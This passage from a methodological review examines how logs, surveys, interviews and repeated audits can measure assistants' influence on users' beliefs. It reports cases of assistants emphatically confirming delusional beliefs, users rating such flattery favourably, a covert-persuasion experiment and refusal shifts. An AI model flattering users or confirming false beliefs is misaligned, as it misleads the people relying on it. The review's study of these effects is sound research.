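The same analysis shows that logs can sometimes support a causal conclusion. In eight states with primary elections in May, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that a primary raised the share by about 20%. Only two of 210 topics rose more than politics in the primary states relative to the others, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that elections lead people to ask more questions about politics, but it doesn't measure how the answers affect their opinions.

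Free Systems also found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The low share of advice is only weak evidence that Claude has little influence, because a fact-filled answer, the most persuasive kind in experiments, could easily be classified as an explanation.

### The growth of information seeking

The largest study of ChatGPT logs, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), is a working paper by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the researchers analyzed about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A model labeled the messages and no human read them. Over a year, seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of use. Total use also grew, so the number of such requests must have risen faster than their share.

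The increase, which gives assistants more chances to influence beliefs, has at least two possible explanations. Existing users may have changed their habits and started asking ChatGPT things they used to look up elsewhere, or newer users may have been more interested in facts than the programmers and students who came before them.

A second set of labels from the same study gives a much higher number. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts "asking" at 49% of messages, against 40% for having ChatGPT do a task and 11% for expressing something. "Asking" covers advice as well as information. A researcher studying false beliefs about medicine might prefer the narrower category, though someone who asks for advice on whether to see a doctor about a rash may also form a new belief about rashes.

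Users can also get information from an assistant when they ask it to do a task. Someone who has ChatGPT write a letter objecting to a new road will probably read the letter's arguments against the road. Neither figure therefore counts every occasion on which an assistant tells someone something about the world.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs

Researchers can also use logs to study what assistants say to people whose beliefs are already far from reality, which would be hard to do in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer app from 12–19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values.

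For beliefs, the researchers measured "reality distortion potential", or whether a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. They measured potential because they could seldom tell from a log what the user ended up believing. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale.

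| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or supplies made-up information |

Opus rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, as severe. The researchers describe patterns in 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, which would be about 0.5% of the total if they found no others. In 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720, users also showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some said Claude had opened their eyes, and others ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of what they believed.

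In the most common pattern, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. Claude rarely invented the distorted belief itself. In a typical severe case, a user took technical glitches and chance meetings as proof of organized surveillance, and Claude told them they were right.

This pattern makes the rates hard to interpret as belief change. A man who is certain that his colleagues are spying on him may be just as certain after Claude agrees, yet the conversation still counts as severe. Claude's agreement may have harmed him by removing a chance to reconsider, and an observer can't measure that from the transcript.

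### False alarms among rare events

Rare events also make small labeling errors important. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious distortion. A classifier (a model that sorts conversations into categories) finds every one of them, but it also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it will produce:

- 100 correct flags, one for each real case;
- 999 false alarms, which is 1% of the 99,900 ordinary conversations.

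Only 100 of the 1,099 flags, about 9%, are correct, although the classifier is right about 99% of all conversations. It would also put the rate at 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. If the researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases found − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.01099 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate. If the researchers thought that rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would calculate about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

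Sharma and colleagues' classifier must be far more accurate than this invented one. It rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe, so its false alarm rate can't be much above 0.076%. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.05% would account for about 750 of the 1,140 severe ratings. Likewise, one false alarm in every 10,000 conversations would account for all 25 conversations classified as requests for voting recommendations.

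The checks that Sharma and colleagues report in the main text of their paper don't show how many of the severe ratings were right. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so Opus never rated the rest.

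The most useful check would be for researchers to read a few hundred flagged conversations from people who have given permission. Reading conversations at random would be slow, because only about one in 1,000 would contain a severe case.

Opus also shares some of the weaknesses of the models it judged. If it learned a false claim about nutrition in training, it will probably rate an answer that repeats the claim as accurate. Human checkers could miss the same error unless they looked the claim up. Measured rates of distortion may therefore be most reliable for blatant cases, such as support for a surveillance fantasy, and least reliable for ordinary factual mistakes that sound reasonable.

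### Why users liked these conversations

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, the share of positive ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs and for those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may favor such conversations in the short term, which is a problem if companies train models to earn good ratings.

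The good ratings from people who adopted a distorted belief may partly reflect how the researchers identified adoption. One sign was a grateful message, such as a user thanking Claude for saving the day, and grateful people tend to give good ratings. The worse-than-average ratings of conversations in which users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted may also reflect the method, since the researchers often identified those conversations by the users' regret.

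The result for potential distortion does not have this problem, because that label depends mainly on what the assistant said. But the result still comes from comparing different conversations. Someone who confides in Claude about a feud with a neighbor may be more likely to rate it favorably than someone whose code won't run, although the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. To show that people prefer flattery, the researchers would have to give comparable users different replies to the same message.

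The share of rated conversations that showed potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic had released new models. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subject areas. But users choose which conversations to rate. If newer models made fewer plain mistakes, users would have rated fewer ordinary failures, and conversations about personal crises would have made up more of the sample even if they were no more common.

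### Beliefs outside the transcript

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether microwaving vegetables destroys their vitamins. It answers that microwaving usually preserves them about as well as other cooking methods do, and he replies, "Thanks, good to know." Any of the following could be true:

- He already believed this and wanted confirmation.
- He doesn't believe the answer but sees no point in arguing with a machine.
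- He believes it until that evening, when he checks a health website and changes his mind.
- He believes it, but he would have found the same answer on the first page he opened if he had searched the web.

In all four cases, the log is the same and his lasting belief is what it would have been without the assistant. In a fifth case, he believed the opposite at first, accepted the answer, and would never have looked elsewhere. Researchers want to count this case, but its log is identical to the other four.

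Users sometimes reveal an earlier belief, for example by writing "I always thought it was bad for them." But people who explain themselves to an assistant may differ from those who don't, so a rate based on their conversations may not apply to other users. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about regret. Someone who follows bad advice may realize the advice was bad a year later, or never, and has little reason to return to the conversation and say so.

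It is just as hard to observe whether users later check what an assistant told them. A log may record a click on a link the assistant provided, but Yazan and colleagues found that people do most of their checking elsewhere.

Comparison groups would help researchers estimate what users would have believed otherwise. A company could randomly give some users a more cautious version of its assistant and compare their logs with those of other users. This would show whether the cautious version leads users to express fewer false beliefs. The company would still have to ask users what they think, because one version might make them less willing to express their beliefs without changing those beliefs.

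### Company control

Only the companies can run such tests, and they usually decide who else may study their logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies that outside researchers have run on an AI company's own usage data.

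The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis, reviewed every cluster description and gave the teams the results. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy, but the teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. For each team, it removed or edited clusters covering about 3% to 4% of conversations, mostly to avoid explaining how users had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic has also published the totals it gave the teams, so others can reanalyze them.

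These terms are fairly generous, but they make mistakes hard to find. The teams could not read the conversations behind a strange result, so they first tested their questions on a public collection called WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Anthropic's data does. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. That was probably sensible, but nobody outside the company could check.

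The pilot also left out conversations from business accounts and from software that other companies build on Claude. A political campaign that wanted a persuasive chatbot would probably build that kind of software. Because Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, outside teams can't follow the same person from month to month. This protects users, but it rules out the most natural design for studying how someone's ideas develop.

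### Tracing ideas in public logs

Public collections of conversations let researchers follow individuals. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Each includes a scrambled version of the user's internet address, so researchers can link conversations from the same connection. This method is imperfect because researchers may mistake a couple on the same home network for one person, or count a student twice if they use ChatGPT both at home and in a library.

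*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses this collection to test whether talking to AI models narrows people's ideas. This could happen if models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to them, and then learn again from what people write. The paper measures the diversity of concepts in people's conversations over a year and reports sudden, lasting drops after new versions of GPT were released.

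The falls fit the hypothesis, but they could have other causes. A new version may attract people with different interests, or lead existing users to bring it a narrower range of tasks. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap. The collection contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, or about five each, which is very little evidence about how any one person's thinking changed. A person may also write about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs.

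WildChat probably has self-selection bias, although the paper describes it as free of such bias. Its users found an unusual website and agreed to let strangers read what they wrote. People with an embarrassing medical question or doubts about their marriage had good reason to go elsewhere, and an assistant's answer could matter a great deal in those conversations.

The choice of log can reverse a result. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares people's early and late conversations in two logs, one from WildChat and one from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Over time, the number of kinds of request and subject fell by about 10–30% among Bing Copilot users. It rose among light and moderate WildChat users and did not change significantly among heavy users. Bing Copilot was part of a search engine, while WildChat was a research project that gave people access to ChatGPT models, so the two probably attracted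 people with different needs.

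## Surveys and interviews

Researchers have to ask people why they believe an assistant's answers, how far they trust it and whether they feel it has influenced them. A conversation log can show that a man thanked his assistant for an answer about vitamins, but not why he believed it. Surveys can also reveal use that other methods miss. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 408 people who had given researchers their ChatGPT histories answered a question about other AI services. Of these, 312 (76%) said they used at least one, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month. Those conversations don't appear in their ChatGPT histories.

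People sometimes check an assistant's answer in ways that leave no digital trace. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* asks how often people discuss a chatbot's answer with a friend, colleague or relative, or with someone who has expertise. A woman who reads an assistant's advice about a mortgage and then phones her brother, an accountant, has checked it, but a browser panel would not record the call.

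### Chatbots as a source of news

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, publishes the Digital News Report, an annual survey of how people get news. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned people online from mid-January to the end of February. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

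The increase is just large enough to take seriously, since the Reuters Institute's *Methodology* advises readers to be very cautious about differences of two points or less. The survey reaches only people who are online, so the 10% is not a share of the world's population. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the samples represent younger English speakers, not the whole country.

Of all respondents, 20% trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 44% of users and 17% of non-users. Because roughly nine in ten respondents are non-users, the overall figure mostly reflects the opinions of people with little experience of chatbots.

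### The 4% who say they click through

The institute asked people who use standalone chatbots for news "how often they click through to original news sources". It asked users of search engines and social media the same about those platforms. It then divided the number of people who answered "always" or "often" by the total number surveyed in 27 markets, including people who never use the platform for news. The results were 4% for chatbots, 19% for search and 17% for social media.

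The 4% is low mainly because only 9% of people in these markets use chatbots for news. About 4 in 9 of those users therefore say they always or often click through. The table repeats this calculation for two countries, with usage figures from the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Its ranges allow for rounding in the published numbers.

| Market | Use chatbots for news | Say they always or often click through, of all respondents | Implied share of users |
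|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 markets | 9% | 4% | 44% (37–53%) |
| South Korea | 14% | 8% | 57% (52–63%) |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 1% | 25% (11–43%) |

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* states in its summary that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news while only 4% regularly click through. The article later explains that the 4% is a share of all respondents, but someone who read only the summary would underestimate clicking among users by a factor of about ten. The Decoder also uses the figure to cast doubt on Google's argument that people can check its AI Overviews, although the survey question was about standalone chatbots.

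The 4% and the 44% are not comparable with the click rates that browser panels record, because they are shares of people rather than shares of visits. "Often" also has no fixed meaning, so someone who opens a source after three answers in ten might reasonably choose "often" or "sometimes". Respondents may forget what they did, or overstate how much they click because it sounds responsible.

The survey is more useful for learning why people click, which click records don't show. Among chatbot users who say they click through, 51% do so for more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. According to The Decoder, 44% of these chatbot users click to verify facts and 43% to check the source, more than on the other platforms. The institute suggests that doubt or curiosity about accuracy may drive more of the clicks from chatbots. That is plausible, but people who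 use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, and they may be more inclined to check information on any platform.

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. A study that counted only visits to outside websites as checking would miss these requests.

### Watching people as they explain themselves

Interviewers can ask about a person's habits and then watch what the person does. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, did this with 27 people in the United States and 26 in India in October 2025. All of them used AI chatbots at least once a week and followed current events at least somewhat closely. CNTI's *About This Study* describes the hour-long video interviews:

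1. For 10 to 15 minutes, the interviewee answered broad questions about news habits.
2. The interviewee shared their screen and put a question to a chatbot, narrating what they were doing.
3. In the last third of the interview, they went through old conversations and explained what other sources they used.

CNTI chose the think-aloud method because people's unaided accounts of their information habits are unreliable. An interviewer who sees someone skip a list of sources can ask why while the person still remembers.

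*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that interviewees tended to treat the presence of links as proof of accuracy. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, recognized some names, and assumed that the answer matched what those sources said. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". This helps explain why broken links raised trust as much as working ones in Li and Aral's experiment.

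Interviewees made an effort to check an answer mainly when much depended on it or when it clashed with what they already thought. One American who wanted to know their rights when immigration agents were in the area moved back and forth between ChatGPT, Gemini and law firms' websites. An Indian interviewee checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking.

If people mostly check what surprises them, they will often not check false answers that agree with their existing beliefs. Similarly, two people interviewed by Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues caught outdated answers because they already knew the subject well. One noticed that every article a chatbot had linked to was from early 2024, and the other had recently received last year's football schedule.

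People seemed to check answers most often by asking a second chatbot the same question. Others used a search engine, social media or someone they trusted. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources, which still relies on the chatbot to report those sources correctly. A few carefully read the linked pages. One would open the articles linked in a ChatGPT answer about Gaza, compare them with the answer, and return with more questions.

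### Why 53 interviews can't give a percentage

Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues state that their interviews don't show how common any behavior is. CNTI selected people to differ in age, income, education and politics, and late in the study it recruited more people over 55 and more Americans without a bachelor's degree because it had too few. This is a good way to discover different habits, but the mix of interviewees reflects CNTI's choices rather than the mix of chatbot users.

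The interviews also varied because each person chose what to demonstrate. Someone who asked about thunder had less reason to check the answer than someone who asked about a visa. People may check answers even if checking didn't come up in their interview. They may also be more careful when a researcher is watching their screen.

The report generally included a theme if at least three people in one country shared it. It says that it avoids quantitative terms, yet it often uses "most" and "few", and it states that 19 of 26 Indians and 18 of 27 Americans used chatbots to look up facts or updates. These words and counts describe only the interviewees, so the study is better evidence for what a larger survey should ask than for how common a behavior is. Such a survey could ask, for example, whether people think that asking a second chatbot counts as checking the first one's answer.

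### Comparing what people report with what they did

Researchers can test self-reports by asking people to estimate their use of a product and then to donate the company's records of that use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) did this with TikTok. For about 60% of people, the recorded time fell within the range they had reported, with a tolerance of 25%. Nearly everyone else had overestimated it. More people (74%) were about right on how often they used TikTok, but about two thirds of the rest had underestimated it. The direction of the error depends on the question, so researchers can't correct survey answers by scaling them all down.

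Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for AI assistants in *LLMs as Oracles*. They studied what they call oracle use, in which people ask an assistant a subjective personal question and want it to supply the judgment, the decision or the words. For example, a user might ask, "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" Asking what factors might make the criticism fair doesn't count as oracle use, because the user still has to make the judgment.

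In one study, 52 Americans reported which of eight roles they gave to AI and ranked those roles by how often they used them. They then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, 140,834 messages in total, to a tool that used Google's Gemini to sort the messages into the same roles. Participants had underestimated how often they used AI as an oracle, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the results.

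Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. When two human experts sorted a test sample into the eight roles plus "not applicable", they chose the same category as Gemini 72% and 74% of the time. The tool also counts messages, while someone who sends forty messages about a breakup in one evening may remember a single occasion. So the comparison shows that people's impressions differ from the labeled record, but not how much of the difference is their mistake.

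The 52 are also a very select group. Of 932 people who started the first survey, 139 qualified, partly because they regularly asked AI about personal matters, and only 52 of those completed the study. People who donate their chats may also differ from people who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or confided more in them. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, donors and non-donors reported using ChatGPT about equally often, but all of them were established users, and donors might differ in other ways.

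Another problem for surveys is that respondents can have an AI assistant write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had done so. Everyone recruited through Prolific said no, while 38.8% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for paid online tasks, said yes. The paper suggests that some of the yes answers may have come from people who clicked at random. Questions about people's reasons, such as why they trust an assistant, are especially vulnerable because they usually require written answers.

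### People as witnesses to their own persuasion

People find it much harder to report persuasion than screen time. To say accurately how much an assistant changed her mind about rent control, a tenant would have to know what she thought before the conversation, what she thinks now, and what she would think now without it. She may remember her earlier view as closer to her present one than it was. She can't observe what she would think without the conversation, so researchers estimate it in experiments with a comparison group.

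Survey respondents may not notice that their beliefs have changed. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which flattering AI made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes without their realizing it. In other cases, people may notice an attempt to persuade them and overestimate its success. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant had less effect on people's opinion of basic income than on how hard they thought it was trying to persuade them.

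Questions about errors also count only the errors that people noticed. *When Should I Trust This?* asks how often people have received false or inaccurate answers from chatbots in the past 30 days. Someone who believed twenty false answers may say "never", and so report fewer errors than a careful user who caught two. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said that a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at some point, but few could describe an instance.

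Perceived influence is worth measuring because people who feel that an assistant is pushing them towards a view may stop using it, whether or not their beliefs have changed.

### Which came first

The gap in trust between users and non-users has at least two possible explanations. Using chatbots may lead people to trust them, or people who already trust them may be more likely to start using them. The Reuters Institute presents trust as affecting whether people use chatbots, but a single survey can't rule out that use also builds trust.

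A third factor can also produce a correlation. Weekly use of chatbots for news is 16% among people who are very left-wing and 15% among those who are very right-wing, compared with 10% overall. Interest in news may explain this difference. The institute points out that people at the extremes tend to be more interested in news, and use is 19% among those who are extremely interested in news versus 7% among those who are not very interested. Comparing extreme and moderate people with the same interest in news would be a fairer test of whether chatbots make people more extreme, though the two groups could still differ in ways that the survey didn't measure.

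Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. Chatbots have more users in countries where more people trust them, and the relationship is strong (R² = 0.81, where 1 would mean that trust predicts use perfectly). But India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which are near the top for both trust and use in the chart that The Decoder reproduces, are the four countries where the samples represent younger English-speakers. Younger people use chatbots for news more, so the relationship may look stronger than it would with samples of whole populations.

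### Asking the same people again

The Digital News Report surveys different people each year, so it can't show whether the 10% in 2026 were the previous year's 7% plus newcomers, or whether most of the earlier users had stopped and a larger group had started. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which happened. It also records their opinions before some of them start using an assistant, so they don't have to recall their earlier views.

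Suppose researchers ask people in January and again in June to rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100.

| Group | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using an assistant in between | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Never used one | 44 | 48 | +4 |

Before they started using an assistant, the new users were already 6 points more supportive than people who never used one. By June, support had risen in both groups and the gap was 8 points. Subtracting the non-users' change from the new users' change leaves 2 points.

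Those 2 points measure the effect of the assistant only if both groups' views would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An earlier survey, say from the previous June, would show whether the future users' views were already changing faster. It would not rule out a cause that began at the same time as the assistant use, such as a new job where colleagues use AI and favor the tax.

Cheng and colleagues applied the same logic to donated chats. Oracle use grew over the years in the combined data, but possibly because later donors behaved differently from earlier ones. When the researchers compared each person only with their own earlier messages, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request still rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who started with oracle requests making up 50% of their personal questions would reach about 58% a year later.

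Repeated surveys need to be large, because few people start using an assistant between one round and the next. If 3% of 2,000 respondents do, the researchers have 60 new users. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average change among those 60 has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points (1.96 × 25 ÷ √60), far too large to detect an effect of 2 points. Waiting longer between rounds yields more new users, but an effect that fades within weeks may be gone before the next round.

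When a survey questions the same people repeatedly, dropout can distort the results if people who lose interest in politics also stop answering. The questions may also change behavior, since someone who is asked every few months whether she checks an assistant's answers may start checking them. Researchers can estimate the effect of the questions by adding some new people in each round and comparing their answers with those of returning participants.

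## Whether these methods can track persuasion across a population

In a persuasion experiment, researchers tell an assistant to persuade. Anyone monitoring persuasion across a whole country doesn't know in advance whether an assistant is persuading people. They have to detect that it has begun to slant its answers, then estimate how many people received those answers and how far their beliefs moved as a result. The table shows what each method can contribute. It includes repeated audits, in which researchers ask an assistant the same questions over weeks or years.

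| Method | Detecting a slant | Counting people exposed | Measuring the change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated audits | Yes, for the questions asked | No | No |
| Conversation logs | Yes, if the labels are accurate | Yes, for one company's users | No |
| Browser panels | Only if the software saves the answers | Yes, for panel members' browsers | Only with surveys and a comparison group |
| Experiments on search pages | No | Only among participants | Only with an added survey |
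| Laboratory studies of checking | No | No | Yes, for the questions tested |
| Single-conversation experiments | No, researchers supply the slant | No | Yes, once a conversation takes place |
| Field experiments lasting weeks | No, researchers supply the slant | Yes, on the study's own platform | Yes |
| Surveys | No | From memory | Yes, but not its cause |

### How many people a study needs

When few people encounter an argument, the average effect across a population is small, and small effects take large samples to detect. Take the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues measured after eight weeks of covert persuasion. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

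n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting shifts in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. With d = 0.034, the study needs about 13,600 people per group.

Researchers need fewer participants if they know what those participants thought beforehand. In the final survey by Velez and colleagues, about 1,154 people had used the covert assistant and 1,412 had not. Without adjustment, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) would be √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or about 0.040 SD. The researchers report 0.018. The square of the ratio is about 0.2, so the adjustment must have removed around four fifths of the variance, presumably mostly through participants' earlier answers about basic income. The required sample shrinks in the same proportion,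 to about 2,800 per group.

Even with this adjustment, the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a study with a standard error of 0.018 will produce a significant result in an ordinary two-sided test slightly less than half the time, so another team could repeat the experiment perfectly and report no effect.

The reduction also requires answers to the same question from an earlier survey. If an assistant starts to favor one side in a dispute that began last week, no earlier survey will have asked about it, and the number needed will be much closer to 13,600.

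The required sample size depends even more on how many people the arguments reach. If the covert arguments had been just as effective but had reached 6% of users instead of 60%, the average effect would have been a tenth as large. The study would then have needed a hundred times as many people, or about 280,000 per group even with the adjustment. Few organizations other than the AI companies could run such a study.

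Tracking persuasion also means testing many beliefs, which produces false positives. A survey that tests 50 beliefs four times a year runs 200 tests, and at a 5% significance threshold, about 10 of them will look significant by chance even if the assistant influences no one. Keeping the chance of any false positive in a round of 50 tests below 5% would require a stricter threshold, which would raise the required sample size from 2,800 to about 6,100.

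### When every user gets the same change

All these estimates require a group of people who were not exposed. Suppose an assistant becomes slightly less favorable to rent control with each new version, for everyone, over two years, and support for rent control among its users falls from 54% to 51%. Rents, news coverage and politicians' speeches have also changed, and no similar users kept the old assistant, so researchers can't tell how much of the drop the assistant caused. People who never use an assistant make a poor comparison group because they differ from users in other ways and may hear the assistant's arguments from friends.

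A sudden change is easier to study because researchers can check whether opinions shifted when it happened. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) did this for the release of ChatGPT. They scored millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum by how closely the wording resembled that of liberal or conservative members of Congress. After the release, liberal and conservative users' comments each moved further toward their own side, enough to put the median user on each side in the most extreme 30%. However, the comments also became less hostile.

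The researchers ran several tests to rule out other causes, such as the 2022 midterm elections. But comments can change without a change in belief. The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the most signs of AI assistance. If a user asks ChatGPT to improve a reply and it writes something more partisan than they would have, their opinion may still be the same.

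Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same comparison at the real launch and at 66 placebo dates. For one measure, all 66 placebo estimates were negative, and the estimate for the real launch fell among them. Anyone who looked only at the launch could have blamed ChatGPT for a decline that was already under way. The main analysis stops six months after the launch, when ChatGPT use was still limited. A longer period would include more ChatGPT users but also more unrelated events.

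New versions of an assistant allow a clearer before-and-after comparison, since people who already use it can receive the change at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* tests whether the range of concepts in conversations narrowed after GPT updates among the most active 1% of users in its data. It compares each person's conversations before and after an update, adjusting for time. All six versions of the analysis pointed to narrowing, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* examines 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Because they chose to try the new model, a new interest may have led to the switch rather than resulted from it.

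*Large Language Lovers* (2026) compares posts on forums for people with AI companions before and after the release of GPT-5. After the release, posts about model changes jumped and posts sharing creative work fell, which shows that an update can change what a community talks about within days.

A staggered release would be more useful, because people still waiting for the new version can serve as the comparison group. The French company Mistral moved its users to a new chat system in phases from 14 September 2026, and the new system gave noticeably more cautious political judgments. A survey comparing users who had moved with those who had not could have tested whether this affected their opinions. The comparison would be trustworthy only if the order in which users moved was unrelated to their characteristics, and a company can best ensure this by choosing the order at random.

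### What repeated audits catch

The evidence about Mistral comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). Twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and to score 15 hypothetical reforms. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces, so the answers reflected what the companies were serving to consumers.

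An auditor first has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Answers on consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the items each day. Against this background, three changes in the services stood out:

- **Mistral.** The average distance of its ratings from zero fell from 3.20 to 2.50 on the day the interface changed, and stayed lower. To a user, the main visible sign was a renamed menu option.
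- **Claude Sonnet 5.** On six days it gave a different date for the end of its training data, and on the same days it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested.
- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days in the week before its successor's release, it gave more neutral ratings, with no other sign that anything had changed.

The timing of the Opus episode shows why the frequency of audits matters. The unusual days were a Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday, Saturday and Monday. A weekly audit on Thursdays or Sundays would have missed them all, and one on any other day would have caught a single odd result that looked like noise.

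Longer audits have found slower changes. *Changing Tunes* followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, with 200 political questions a week. The answers stayed mostly neutral but became more hedged and drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that records when models refuse to answer questions on 421 social topics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that AI Watchman detected an apparent rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion while Texas legislators were debating abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. The timing may reflect a decision by the company, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone.

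An audit that finds no change is harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of the drift studies it reviews reported the smallest change they could have detected. If an auditor asks one question 20 times a week and the true refusal rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the standard error of the difference between two weeks is about 11 percentage points, so the auditor will usually miss the change. If the same change affects 50 questions, pooling them cuts the standard error to about 1.6 points and makes the change obvious. A broad political slant is therefore much easier to detect than a slant on one issue.

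### An audit with liberal and conservative users

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether assistants answer political questions differently depending on who is asking. The experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A conversation about abortion goes roughly like this:

1. Over seven messages, an invented user chats about the topic and reveals a randomly assigned position, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. In some conversations, the user reveals nothing.
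2. The user asks whether abortion should be legal, then presses twice for a direct answer.
3. The user asks the model to guess their politics on a 0–10 scale, which checks that it noticed the position.
4. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also act as judges and decide whether each answer takes a position. If it does, they place it between 0 (illegal in all cases) and 10 (legal in all cases).

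The judges agreed on 93.9% of the answers, and the main results held with either judge's scores alone. On a sample of 700, their scores were within one point of a human's 78% of the time, which is good enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time, and its average position ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused every user, while Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Counting each refusal as a neutral 5 would have given Gemma and Claude almost the same position.

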